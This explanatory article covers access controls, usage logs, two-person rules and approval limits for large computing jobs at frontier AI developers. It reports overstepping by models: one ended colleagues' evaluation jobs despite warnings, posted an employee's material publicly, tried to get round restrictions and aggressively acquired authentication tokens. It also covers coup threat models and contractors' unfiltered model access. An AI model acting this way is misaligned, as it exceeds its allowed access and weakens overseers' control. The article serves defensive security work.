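# Access controls, usage logs and two-person rules for staff who use frontier AI models

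## Why developers restrict and record their own staff's use of AI models

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, trains AI models that are at or near the most capable available. Its employees usually work with those models before anyone outside the company can, sometimes in versions that lack the usual safety restrictions. Access controls set which employees may use the models and for what purpose. Usage logs record who asked which model or machine to do what, and when. A two-person rule prevents any one employee from taking a serious action alone. Banks and armies have long used controls like these. AI companies have published only some details of their own controls, and much of the writing on the subject consists of proposals.

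### What staff do with unreleased models

Internal use means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model, before or apart from any public release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also count released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems private, possibly permanently, because a firm that automates its own research with a model has little reason to let competitors use it.

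The time that models spend in internal use before release varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release.

Anthropic briefly restricted its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its internal agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, often on an employee's behalf) for 24 hours. During that time only a small group could test it, and staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick checks. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and wide internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic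 announced the model on April 7 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use during those weeks, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted an employee's code-related material on a public web page against the employee's wishes. These were faults of the model, not misconduct by staff, but they are relevant to record-keeping because the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic found it only by monitoring internal use afterwards.

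Staff may also work with a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals. Such a version is useful for safety testing, because a company learns little about whether its model could help someone make a weapon if the model declines to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only Mythos Preview in a trial of this kind, on virology protocols, and has since tested a helpful-only variant of a later model, Mythos 5.1, for its ability to run influence campaigns. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists other things that internal systems can do and a customer's chatbot cannot: read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Some employees can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request.

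All this gives insiders, meaning anyone with authorized access, including contractors, administrators and executives, unusual power to do harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that a strong internal model is both a powerful tool for a malicious insider and a valuable thing to steal. They worry about sabotage of the company's own research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, and theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model without the developer. They say the concern would be weaker if there were evidence that the internal model helps an insider hardly more than models already on sale. That may often be true of a model that reaches the public within weeks, in which case the real concern is the helpful-only version. It was plainly not true of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which were the reason Anthropic withheld the model from the public.

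### The argument from concentrated power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives a more alarming reason for controls. It argues that a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. One way is for a few people inside a company or government to gain exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's.

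The argument for these controls starts from a forecast that AI systems will outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Forethought grants that experts disagree about whether and when this will happen, and that nobody knows how large an edge AI would have over people in politics and strategy. There is now some evidence on hacking. Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and outside testers judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks from start to finish. However, it failed the same testers' simulated attack on an industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. The forecast about hacking therefore looks much less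 speculative than it did in April 2025, but the forecasts about weapons and politics are about as speculative as they were then.

The argument also assumes that very few companies will end up with the best AI systems, since rivals with equally strong AI could keep one another in check. Forethought expects this concentration because training costs keep rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from the rest, and governments may merge projects for security. The main reason for doubt is in Forethought's footnotes. Each year, costs at the frontier grow about 2.5-fold, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold, so less wealthy groups can often catch up in one to a couple of years. The number of organisations training near-frontier models had also been growing. Forethought replies that a lead of months could be decisive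 once AI does the research. That depends on how much research would speed up, and research has not yet been fully automated.

Next, access inside the leading company narrows to a handful of people. Forethought describes two ways this could happen. First, as models become more dangerous, the company restricts who may use them, but a chief executive can demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find that hard to refuse. Second, AI takes over the work of the researchers, who until then needed the models to do their jobs, and senior leaders may be the only people left with access. However, companies have a strong interest in keeping access wide. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release but still opened it to wide internal use after one day of extra checks, because staff get more done with the best model available.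 Automating the researchers' work could weaken this reason for wide access, but that is only conjecture.

The small group must also be able to hide what its models can do. When Forethought published its argument, no law required developers to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. California and New York have since passed laws that require reports on the risks of internal use. These laws weaken the premise on paper, but the practical effect is unclear because Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent means of verification.

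Finally, the group has to turn its advantage into control of a country. It might design weapons without human engineers who could blow the whistle, hack into military robots already in service, or use AI advice to plan a conventional takeover. Some coups have needed very few people. According to Forethought, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But such coups succeed because the rest of the army stands aside, and Forethought also says that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Hacking robots or designing new weapons avoids this obstacle only if armies come to rely on autonomous systems, or if someone can build an arsenal unnoticed.

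The conclusion depends on five uncertain steps, so its probability is modest unless one thinks each step very likely. A reader who doubts it can still accept most of the controls, because they also guard against theft and sabotage.

Forethought recommends that developers log internal use of their models and review the logs together with information about each user's role, so that a reviewer can compare what someone asked for with what their job requires. For AI research that could serve good or bad ends, it suggests that the company could allow the work and examine it afterwards, or train the model to refuse until several people have signed off. It recommends more signatures and closer review for projects that use a lot of computing power, because they could produce a powerful model without safeguards. It also says that no single team or small group of executives should have much stronger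 research AI than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power.

That last recommendation is in tension with ordinary security advice, which is to give as few people access as possible. A short list protects against theft and misuse by employees, but a list of only the chief executive and two deputies creates the situation the argument warns about. Forethought would rather share dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as employees from different teams, auditors and government institutes. Where even that is too risky, it wants several trusted parties to be able to monitor how the capability is used. The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, and it matters at least as much whether anyone on the list can use the models without being logged.

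### When the person to constrain runs the company

Corporate security normally works on management's behalf. Leaders, or people they appoint, decide who may enter which system, and they worry mainly about employees or contractors who steal, leak or sabotage. The reporting scheme of Delaney and colleagues mostly follows this approach. It covers background checks, the number of employees and contractors at each level of access, and records of security violations. Forethought regards senior executives as the gravest insider threat and wants security measures that also work against them. It would therefore treat an exemption for the chief executive, a small irregularity in most firms, as the failure the measures are meant to prevent.

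Someone with authority over the security team can order a control removed, and Forethought concedes that a determined leader might remove many of the controls it proposes. It replies that some safeguards are partly controlled by outsiders, as when a government contract sets the terms on which a model may be used. It also argues that a leader has no good excuse for abolishing a control that takes little of researchers' time, and that many people who would misuse power are opportunists, who would use means already available to them but would not dismantle a safeguard first. This last claim is a guess about human character, but it is useful to designers because it implies that a control can do some good even if it can be abolished, provided that nobody can abolish it without others noticing.

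### Three rules and three actions

Most controls on staff combine three rules that are much older than AI.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For example, a researcher testing how a model answers questions about pathogens might get the helpful-only version for three weeks, but no access to the weights. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access to internal models based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance.

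Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive process so that no single role controls all of it. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice cannot also release the payment. A developer can apply the same idea by having one engineer write a change to a model and a different team install it.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve an action before it happens. It is also called dual authorization, or multi-party approval when it involves two or more people. For example, some bank vaults have two combinations, and no employee knows both. The rule differs from separation of duties, in which each person handles a different step, because both people decide on the same step.

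Developers need to control three kinds of staff action. Employees can query a model, asking for anything from help with code to an attack plan. They can start large computing jobs, which with enough computing power could train a new model or strip the safeguards from an existing one. They can also change a deployed model's weights or system prompt, which affects everyone who relies on it. Queries are numerous and few matter much, so logging suits them better than prior approval. Large jobs and changes to deployed models are much rarer, so a second person can review each one.

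An invented developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 600 may use its newest unreleased model and 40 its helpful-only version. Twenty people can approve requests, and 12 administrators can change permissions, systems or logs. The company owns 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Its staff and their agents send 2 million requests a day to internal models, or about 670 per employee, so agents must account for most of them. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it found attempts by the model to get round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). At that rate, with one completion per request, this developer's logs could hold up to 200 such attempts a day.

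## Deciding who may query which model

At the invented developer, 600 people may use the newest unreleased model and 40 may use its helpful-only version. To decide who goes on each list, a company needs to know which models it has, how dangerous each one is, what each employee needs it for and when that work will end. The lists go out of date quickly because employees change jobs, contractors come and go, and agents often act with more access than their tasks need.

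### Listing the models and sorting them by danger

A developer usually runs more models than its customers see. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at frontier developers, recommends a full inventory of them. The inventory would include models that do internal jobs, such as watching other models for misbehaviour. The essay also lists helpful-only versions and "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour. Other versions have extra skill or looser restrictions in fields such as hacking. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber in this way and offers it to vetted security specialists. Safety teams also sometimes train a copy of a model on dangerous material, for example in biology, to find out how much harm it could do after release.

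Some of these models may never be tested for dangerous capabilities, particularly small research copies that nobody intends to release. The essay therefore proposes an automated process that checks every internal model and picks out the ones that need full evaluation. The check would cover what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and how it differs from the model it came from. It would also cover what could happen if someone stole or tampered with the model, or if the model itself acted against the company.

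Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers one such system, called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic has no plans to release it, and it has not completed all of the company's pre-release tests. A cautious company would put such a model in its most restricted class until the tests are complete.

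Capability alone is a poor basis for sorting models, because a helpful-only version of last year's model may answer a question about pathogens that this year's much stronger model refuses. The inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each version. According to the essay, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 grouped models by name, so internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 apparently shared one entry. That may be good enough for a public document, but permission to use "Opus 4.6" would be dangerously vague if it also covered a copy without safeguards.

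### What a person can do with a model

Two employees with access to the same model may be able to do very different things with it. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report separately who can send requests to a model, who can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data) and who can access its weights, with a separate count for versions with reduced safety filters. Kwon and Casper add configuration, which covers the system prompt, the model's behavioural guidelines and the tools connected to it. The invented developer might divide access as follows.

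| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Who needs it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type questions and read answers | Most of the 600 people on the newest model's list | When the person's role changes, with a review every 90 days |
| API queries | Send requests from a program, in large numbers | Engineers and researchers among the 600 | As for chat, with a cap on requests |
| Helpful-only version | Get answers that the standard version refuses to give | The 40 safety testers and researchers | After eight hours |
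| Fine-tuning | Change the model's behaviour by further training | Researchers on a named project | When the training job ends |
| Configuration | Change the system prompt or connected tools | Engineers who maintain the service | After the change |
| Weights | Copy the model | Almost nobody, since the software that runs the model can read the weights itself | After a single maintenance task |

These kinds of access have no simple ranking. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so an employee with fine-tuning rights over the standard version may be able to make a helpful-only one. Limiting the helpful-only version to a list of 40 people therefore achieves little if all 600 users can fine-tune the standard one. Access to weights is different again, because the company cannot recall a copy the way it can cancel a login. Delaney and colleagues would therefore include the weights of retired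 models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily forget once nobody queries them.

Each grant should specify a person, a model version, a kind of access, a purpose, an approver, an expiry time and, for long-lasting access, a review date. For example, a biologist might get the helpful-only version for eight hours and up to 2,000 requests, to test whether its answers on virology go beyond those of public models. The purpose is the easiest part to neglect. "Research" covers nearly everything an AI company does, so the purpose should be more specific, such as "virology comparison", so that a later reviewer can check the requests against it.

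### Roles, attributes and temporary grants

Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs, and each person gets the permissions of the job they hold. Anyone on the biology testing team, for example, can use the models that team needs. This is simple to run and audit, since a manager can see who has access by checking the list of team members. But roles are crude, so a biology tester who spends six months on hacking evaluations keeps the biology permissions throughout. If the company creates a new role for every such case, it soon has hundreds of roles and nobody remembers what they all allow.

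Under attribute-based access control, a program checks facts about the person, the model and the circumstances each time someone makes a request. A rule might allow use of the helpful-only version only to people who have completed biosafety training, have an open biology project and are working on a company laptop. Access ends as soon as one of these conditions is no longer met, such as when the project closes. The rules depend on accurate personnel and project records. Finding out who can use a given model is also harder, because someone has to run the rule against all 3,000 staff.

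Under just-in-time access, nobody has a permission until they ask for it. An employee states a purpose, an approver or an automatic rule grants the request, and the permission expires by itself. OpenAI manages access requests through an internal service called AccessManager. Emergency access, which skips the approver, needs its own safeguards.

Expiring grants reduce the time that staff have access to a model. If the 40 people on the helpful-only list have standing access, each has it for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, or 28,800 hours in total. If each instead gets five eight-hour grants a month, the total falls by about 94%, to 1,600 hours.

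This figure somewhat overstates the benefit. A person who works 20 eight-hour days is at work for 160 hours a month, or 6,400 hours for the whole group, so 22,400 of the 27,200 hours removed are evenings, nights and weekends. Removing those hours is still worthwhile, because it shuts out a stranger who has stolen a password and stops an agent that someone has left running. Expiry does much less to limit an employee who intends to misuse the model during the working day. It cuts access in working hours from 6,400 hours to 1,600 across the group, or 75%, and the employee can wait for a day with a valid grant.

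Five grants each for 40 people also means 200 requests a month. Each of the 20 approvers would handle ten, or one every other working day, which leaves time to read them. If the company required all 600 users of its newest model to get a fresh approval every day, the approvers would receive about 12,000 requests a month, or 30 each per working day, and many would start approving without reading. Just-in-time access therefore suits powers that are dangerous and rarely needed, while roles suit everyday work. The methods also work well together. Membership of a testing team can determine who may ask for the helpful-only version, an attribute rule can check the person's training and laptop, and the grant can expire in the evening.

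### Permissions that narrow as models improve

Stix and colleagues propose that companies adopt an internal usage policy setting out which employees and AI systems may use each internal model, for what purposes and under what conditions. Staff would have to commit to it, much as customers accept terms of service. At a minimum, selected staff, such as security researchers with clearance, would have full access, and others, such as product and sales teams, would have limited access or none. They also suggest regular security assessments and compulsory training before staff get access.

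The main principle of the proposal by Stix and colleagues is that permissions should become narrower as models become more capable. The company would define, in its published safety policy, the test results that trigger restrictions, and run the tests before staff start using the model. An oversight board would use the results to decide which groups of employees may use the model and what they may do with it. The board would also audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss or when new evidence about a model's abilities appears. Technical limits such as expiring digital passes, request caps and separate networks would back up its decisions. Stix and colleagues also suggest limiting the share of critical code that an internal model can write on its own.

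Testing a model before giving staff access is sensible, because it is hard to take a useful tool away from people who have built their work around it. The principle of narrowing access as models become more capable is harder to apply. If every gain in ability reduced the number of people with access, many staff would lose their best coding tool, and eventually only a handful of people could use the model, as Forethought fears.

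A workable version of the principle would restrict the dangerous kinds of access first. As models improve, fewer people would be able to fine-tune them, change their configuration or use them without safeguards, while ordinary chat would stay fairly open. Stix and colleagues allow for this, accepting that some people may need only specific features of a model. This approach depends on safeguards that work against employees as well as customers. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report whether their models reliably refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorized internal users.

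### Agents that borrow an employee's permissions

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the login of the employee who started it. The agent can then read, change and delete everything the employee can. If a researcher asks an agent to summarise last week's experiments, the agent needs to read only one folder, but it also inherits the researcher's right to start training jobs and query the helpful-only version. When Mythos Preview ended colleagues' evaluation jobs, the login it was using presumably gave it access to them.

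Agents may also seek more access than they start with. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, as showing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". Authentication tokens are digital passes that let a program into a system, so an agent that collects them can gain powers nobody meant to give it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's August 2026 report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

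Drawing on earlier work on AI safety, Stix and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as a "principal" with its own identity and permissions. The company can then give an agent only those of the employee's permissions that the task needs. In the example above, the agent gets read access to one folder and loses it when the summary is done. Separate identities also make it possible to tell from the logs what the agent did and what its user did.

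The rule has to hold when agents call other agents, which Kwon and Casper describe as common to some internal systems. Otherwise an employee who is not allowed to use the helpful-only version could get answers from it by asking a general assistant, which could pass the request to a testing agent that has access. To prevent this, the system should attach the employee's permissions to the request and check them at each step. An agent should also be unable to approve a request for its own access. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether models can raise their own level of access, and whether they can run commands or modify code and with what privileges.

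With so many requests a day, all this checking has to be automatic. People would approve the rules and the unusual exceptions.

### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

A contractor's access caused the best-documented failure of this kind so far. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents it had viewed.

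*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News that it had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

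Anthropic's August report very probably describes the same incident, although press accounts of the report do not make the connection. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and annotate model outputs, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block biological-weapons content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same account of the key, the tip and the 90 minutes.

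David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had offered the model to about 40 companies, and he thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He is right that giving more people access makes a leak more likely, but this leak seems to have come through Anthropic's own supplier, so halving the number of partner companies would have made no difference.

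The incident suggests more specific requirements. The system must check each request against a named person and a current grant, so that knowing a model's location is never enough to use it. A vendor's key should work only for the models that vendor is assigned to work with. A new model should be closed to every vendor until someone grants access. The company should also be able to detect use outside a contractor's assignment without waiting for a tip.

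Anthropic's report also disclosed a much larger gap on the same kind of platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological-weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on model answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the recording of flagged exchanges. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated would-be attackers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, had staff read a selection, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

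Two of the steps described earlier would have reduced this risk. Anthropic admits that its February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so an inventory should list the routes by which people reach each model as well as the models themselves. The great majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, but some of the work is rating a fixed set of answers, which requires seeing only those answers. Any count of people with access has to include contractors, since a count of employees alone would have missed these 50,000.

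### Job changes and shared passwords

Staff tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs. An engineer who moves from safety testing to sales will ask for the new access needed on the first day, but has no reason to ask anyone to remove the old access. After three moves, the engineer may be able to use more models than any current colleague. The remedy is to link access to the personnel system, so that a change of job automatically cancels the old permissions and the new manager requests only what the new job needs. The same link should cut off people who leave and contractors whose assignments end.

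Periodic reviews are a useful second check, but they are slow. If managers review access every 90 days and people change jobs at random times, an outdated permission stays in place for 45 days on average before anyone checks it. A permission granted for eight hours expires within eight hours of a job change.

Shared credentials undo most of these measures. If a team of 12 uses one key, the company cannot tell who sent a request, cannot withdraw one person's access without disrupting the other 11, and may forget to replace the key when someone leaves. Programs need their own keys because many jobs run without a person logged in. Each program's key should have a named owner, work only for that program and one set of models, and expire unless the owner renews it.

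### The cost to research and safety testing

Tight access slows people down, including those working on safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their usual safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testers who must wait days for an unrestricted version will run fewer tests. Wide access also helps safety, because ordinary use can reveal faults that a small group of testers misses, as it did with Mythos Preview.

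Still, safety testing does not justify a general exemption. The incidents that Anthropic assessed happened during tests. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' real systems because an evaluation partner's supposedly isolated test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access. The testers had a good reason to use versions without safeguards, but permission could have depended on an automatic check that the environment was offline. An attribute-based rule can include such a condition, and it takes the tester very little time.

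*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that security proposals that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inertia, and it recommends that companies regularly survey employees about how stronger controls would affect their work. It also recommends applying the strictest measures first to internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one, which would spare most everyday work. The essay does not measure this burden, so the case for these controls rests partly on the belief that a careful company can keep delays short.

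At the invented developer, handling 200 requests a month would take only 50 hours of staff time if a tester spent ten minutes on each request and an approver spent five. Waiting would probably take up more time, since an hour's delay on each request adds up to 200 hours. The company can avoid much of that delay by approving a whole testing project in advance, say for three weeks, and letting the testers switch on their own eight-hour grants during the project after logging in again.

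Exploratory work is harder to accommodate because researchers often cannot say in advance what they will query. A rule that demands a precise purpose will encourage them to invent one. It would be better to accept "open-ended exploration" as a purpose, with a lower cap on requests and closer reading of the logs afterwards. That purpose is a reasonable basis for granting an afternoon with a helpful-only model, but a poor one for granting a year of standing access.

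## Requiring approval for large computing jobs

Limits on who may query a model do not stop an employee from training a new one or running thousands of copies of an existing one. Both need many accelerators for a long time, so a developer can control them by controlling staff access to accelerators on the cluster, the linked machines that run the company's computing jobs. A job is a single piece of work, such as a training run or a batch of tests.

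Developers have published very little about how they approve large computing jobs. One of the few detailed accounts comes from Runway, which trains video-generation models. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes the company's queues and quotas as a way to keep expensive hardware busy and mentions no approval aimed at misuse. Stix and colleagues say no employee should be able to run large fine-tuning jobs without monitoring. They suggest multi-party authorization and usage limits, but don't specify how large a job should be before it needs approval. RAND's long study of AI security (2024) covers only the theft of model weights. The documentation of ordinary scheduling software is the best guide to what is technically possible.

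### How a job reaches the machines

Kueue is free software that controls when jobs start on clusters run with Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines. Kueue's *Admission* describes a process in which an employee submits a request stating how many accelerators the job needs, and the request enters a queue. Each queue has a quota, the share of the cluster that its users may occupy. If enough of the quota is free, Kueue reserves the requested amount. It then runs any further checks the company has configured. Once these all pass, a separate program called the scheduler picks the machines and the job starts.

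Those further checks are the natural place for an approval. According to Kueue's *Admission Check*, a company can connect its own program as a check, and the job cannot start until that program gives a positive answer. A form that staff are supposed to fill in before a launch does not enforce approval, because the cluster will run the job either way. If Kueue cannot find the check, or the program behind it is not active, Kueue marks the whole queue as inactive, which is safer than letting jobs start without approval.

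Slow approvals can waste computing capacity because Kueue reserves quota before the checks begin. If a request for 2,000 accelerators waits 16 hours overnight for a signature, up to 32,000 accelerator-hours are wasted. It would be better for staff to get approval before submitting a job, so that the check only has to confirm that a valid approval exists and matches the request.

The check also has to cover every job. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* shows administrators how to reject jobs that name no queue, and jobs that declare no resources, which would otherwise count as using nothing. These policies apply only in the parts of the cluster that administrators have marked, so a company must mark every part that has accelerators. Slurm, another widely used scheduler, can limit job size and an account's total use, but only if administrators turn on enforcement, according to its *Resource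 Limits*. Kafonek and Dorsey found debugging programs and system components using accelerators that Kueue did not account for, so a company should compare the queue's record with measurements from the machines themselves.

### What the approver needs to see

At the invented developer, a request for a large training run might look like this.

| Item | Example | What the approver can judge |
|---|---|---|
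| Purpose | Improve the newest model's coding | Whether the run belongs to an agreed project |
| Model | Exact version of the starting weights | Whether the run starts from a restricted model |
| Data | Two named datasets | Whether the data could teach dangerous skills or remove refusals |
| Accelerators | 2,000 | Whether the purpose needs so many |
| Duration | Ten days | The total hours, and when the approval ends |
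| Network access | Internal storage only | Whether the job could send weights outside the company |
| Owner | A named researcher and a deputy | Who answers questions about the run |

The cluster's software can fill in the request's accelerators, duration, starting weights and network access from the job itself, which is more reliable than asking the owner to type them. A person has to state the purpose. Approvers need these details because a project name and a number aren't enough to judge a job, though the details don't ensure a good decision. An approval should be valid only for the job as described, so changing the data or starting weights requires a new one. Since a training run creates a model, the approval should also create an entry in the company's inventory, with a list of who may use the model.

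### Setting a limit and adding up smaller jobs

Suppose the developer requires approval for any job above 50,000 accelerator-hours. A run on 2,000 accelerators for ten days uses 480,000 hours, so it needs approval. Ten jobs of 48,000 hours each use the same total, but none of them needs approval. A long run can be split this way without any bad intent, because training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and can resume from them in a new job.

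The company has to add up each project's hours over a period, say 30 days, and require approval when the next job would take the total over the limit. In the example, the first job of 48,000 hours would start without approval, and the second would need approval because it would bring the total to 96,000.

How well a limit on total hours works depends on the period it covers. Slurm can keep running totals for each user or account, and administrators can set those totals to decay gradually or reset at intervals. With a monthly reset, a project could use 50,000 hours at the end of one month and 50,000 more at the start of the next. A rolling 30-day window prevents this, but a project that kept 69 accelerators running all year would stay just under the limit and use about 600,000 hours, more than the ten-day run. A second limit on the yearly total would catch it. The company should also keep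 totals for each person and each starting model, because anyone who can open a new project could use it to get around a per-project limit.

A limit of 50,000 hours is fairly generous. It equals less than six years of work by one accelerator, and RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of such years to train. A job just under the limit could not have produced GPT-4 from scratch, but it could change a finished model a great deal. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 accelerators where a single project further trained existing models of about 70 billion parameters for medical use. A week on 256 of those accelerators comes to about 43,000 hours, which would need no approval under this rule. The same limit also allows more computation as hardware improves. Konishi and colleagues expected their H100 chips to do two to three times the language-model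 work of the earlier A100, so a developer should revise the limit with each new generation.

No practical limit on accelerator-hours will catch the smallest fine-tuning jobs. In an unofficial benchmark on the same cluster, unrelated to safeguards, eight accelerators adapted a 70-billion-parameter model to a new task in 28 minutes, which is under four accelerator-hours. Technical staff also fine-tune models routinely in their research, as Forethought notes in calling for more work on guarding against misuse of fine-tuning. A partial answer is an additional rule that any job that loads restricted weights, whatever its size, needs either its own approval or an existing fine-tuning grant for that project.

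### How many jobs would need approval

Suppose staff start 5,000 jobs a month, which use 10 million of the 14.4 million accelerator-hours that 20,000 accelerators can supply. Sixty large jobs use 8 million of the 10 million hours, an average of about 133,000 each, and the other 4,940 jobs average about 400. If only the 60 large jobs exceed the limit, each of the 20 approvers reads three requests a month. At an hour per request, approvals take the company 60 hours a month. If every job needed approval, each approver would read 250 requests a month, or about 12 per working day.

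The smaller jobs still use 2 million hours, enough for four of the ten-day runs, so the project totals are needed. These totals should add few requests in a normal month. If 100 projects shared those hours evenly, each would use 20,000, well below the limit.

In one medical project, Konishi and colleagues found that jobs on 17 or more machines, each with eight accelerators, accounted for 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of accelerator time. Single-machine jobs accounted for 76.9% and used 1.8% of the time. One medical project may not resemble a frontier developer, but *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) also found that fewer than 7% of jobs requested more than eight accelerators.

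In the same project, declared length was a poor guide to actual use. Researchers often set a run's maximum length high and stopped it once the model had learned enough, and jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of accelerator time. A limit on declared hours will therefore send some fairly small jobs to the approvers, but a limit on hours already used would take effect only after a large job was well under way. The developer can count the declared hours when a job starts and replace them with the actual hours when it ends, though this will lead to a few unnecessary requests.

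### Running thousands of agents

A rule that covers only training misses inference, which means running a finished model to get answers or actions and produces no new weights. Someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack may not need to train anything. If each accelerator can serve five agents at once, an assumption that depends heavily on the model, then one person with 2,000 accelerators could run 10,000 agents day and night at a company with 3,000 staff. Forethought's fear that one person could command an enormous AI workforce is mainly about inference. A training-only rule would also cause arguments over reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, because producing the attempts is itself inference.

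The approval limit should therefore apply to all accelerator-hours, whatever they are used for. This is harder to do for inference, because a training run is a job with a start and an end, while a model service usually runs all the time and is shared by many people. An employee could run 10,000 agents on that service without starting a new job on the cluster, so a check at the job queue would miss them.

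For shared services, the program that receives requests for the model should enforce the limit. It can estimate the accelerator time each request uses, add it to the project's total, and, once the total reaches the limit, reject further requests until someone approves them. It can also cap the number of agents one person runs at once. Agents started by other agents should count towards the total of the person who started the first one.

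Staff may also be able to start a private copy of a model service on the cluster. According to Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName*, administrators need to change the default configuration to control the usual forms of long-running service. A developer that sets up approval only for training jobs could easily overlook this step.

Some large inference jobs are routine, such as testing a new model on a long list of questions, and a testing team could have an approved monthly allowance for them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the computing resources for both inference and training among the things outsiders might want a developer to prove. A company that keeps a single total for both could answer questions about them more easily.

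### Jobs that grow after approval

The ten-day run uses 48,000 hours a day, so extending it by little more than a day would use as many hours as the approval limit. The scheduler should warn the team early enough to request more time, then stop the job when its approved time runs out. The team loses little work if the job has saved a recent checkpoint.

Some jobs can also take on more accelerators while they run. Kueue's *Elastic Workloads* describes a feature, still in beta, that lets a job shrink freely but requires a new request before it can grow. The job continues at its old size until Kueue admits the larger version. The company can therefore require a second approval before the job grows, and the approver should see the new total as well as the increase.

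Approvers can also withdraw approval after a job starts, since Kueue removes a running job if one of its checks changes to "rejected". But adding a new check does not affect running jobs, and Slurm does not cancel running jobs when administrators lower a limit. A company that introduces an approval rule must therefore review the jobs already running by hand. Several of these could be large, since 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 machines that Konishi and colleagues recorded ran for more than a week.

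### Accelerators reserved for leadership projects

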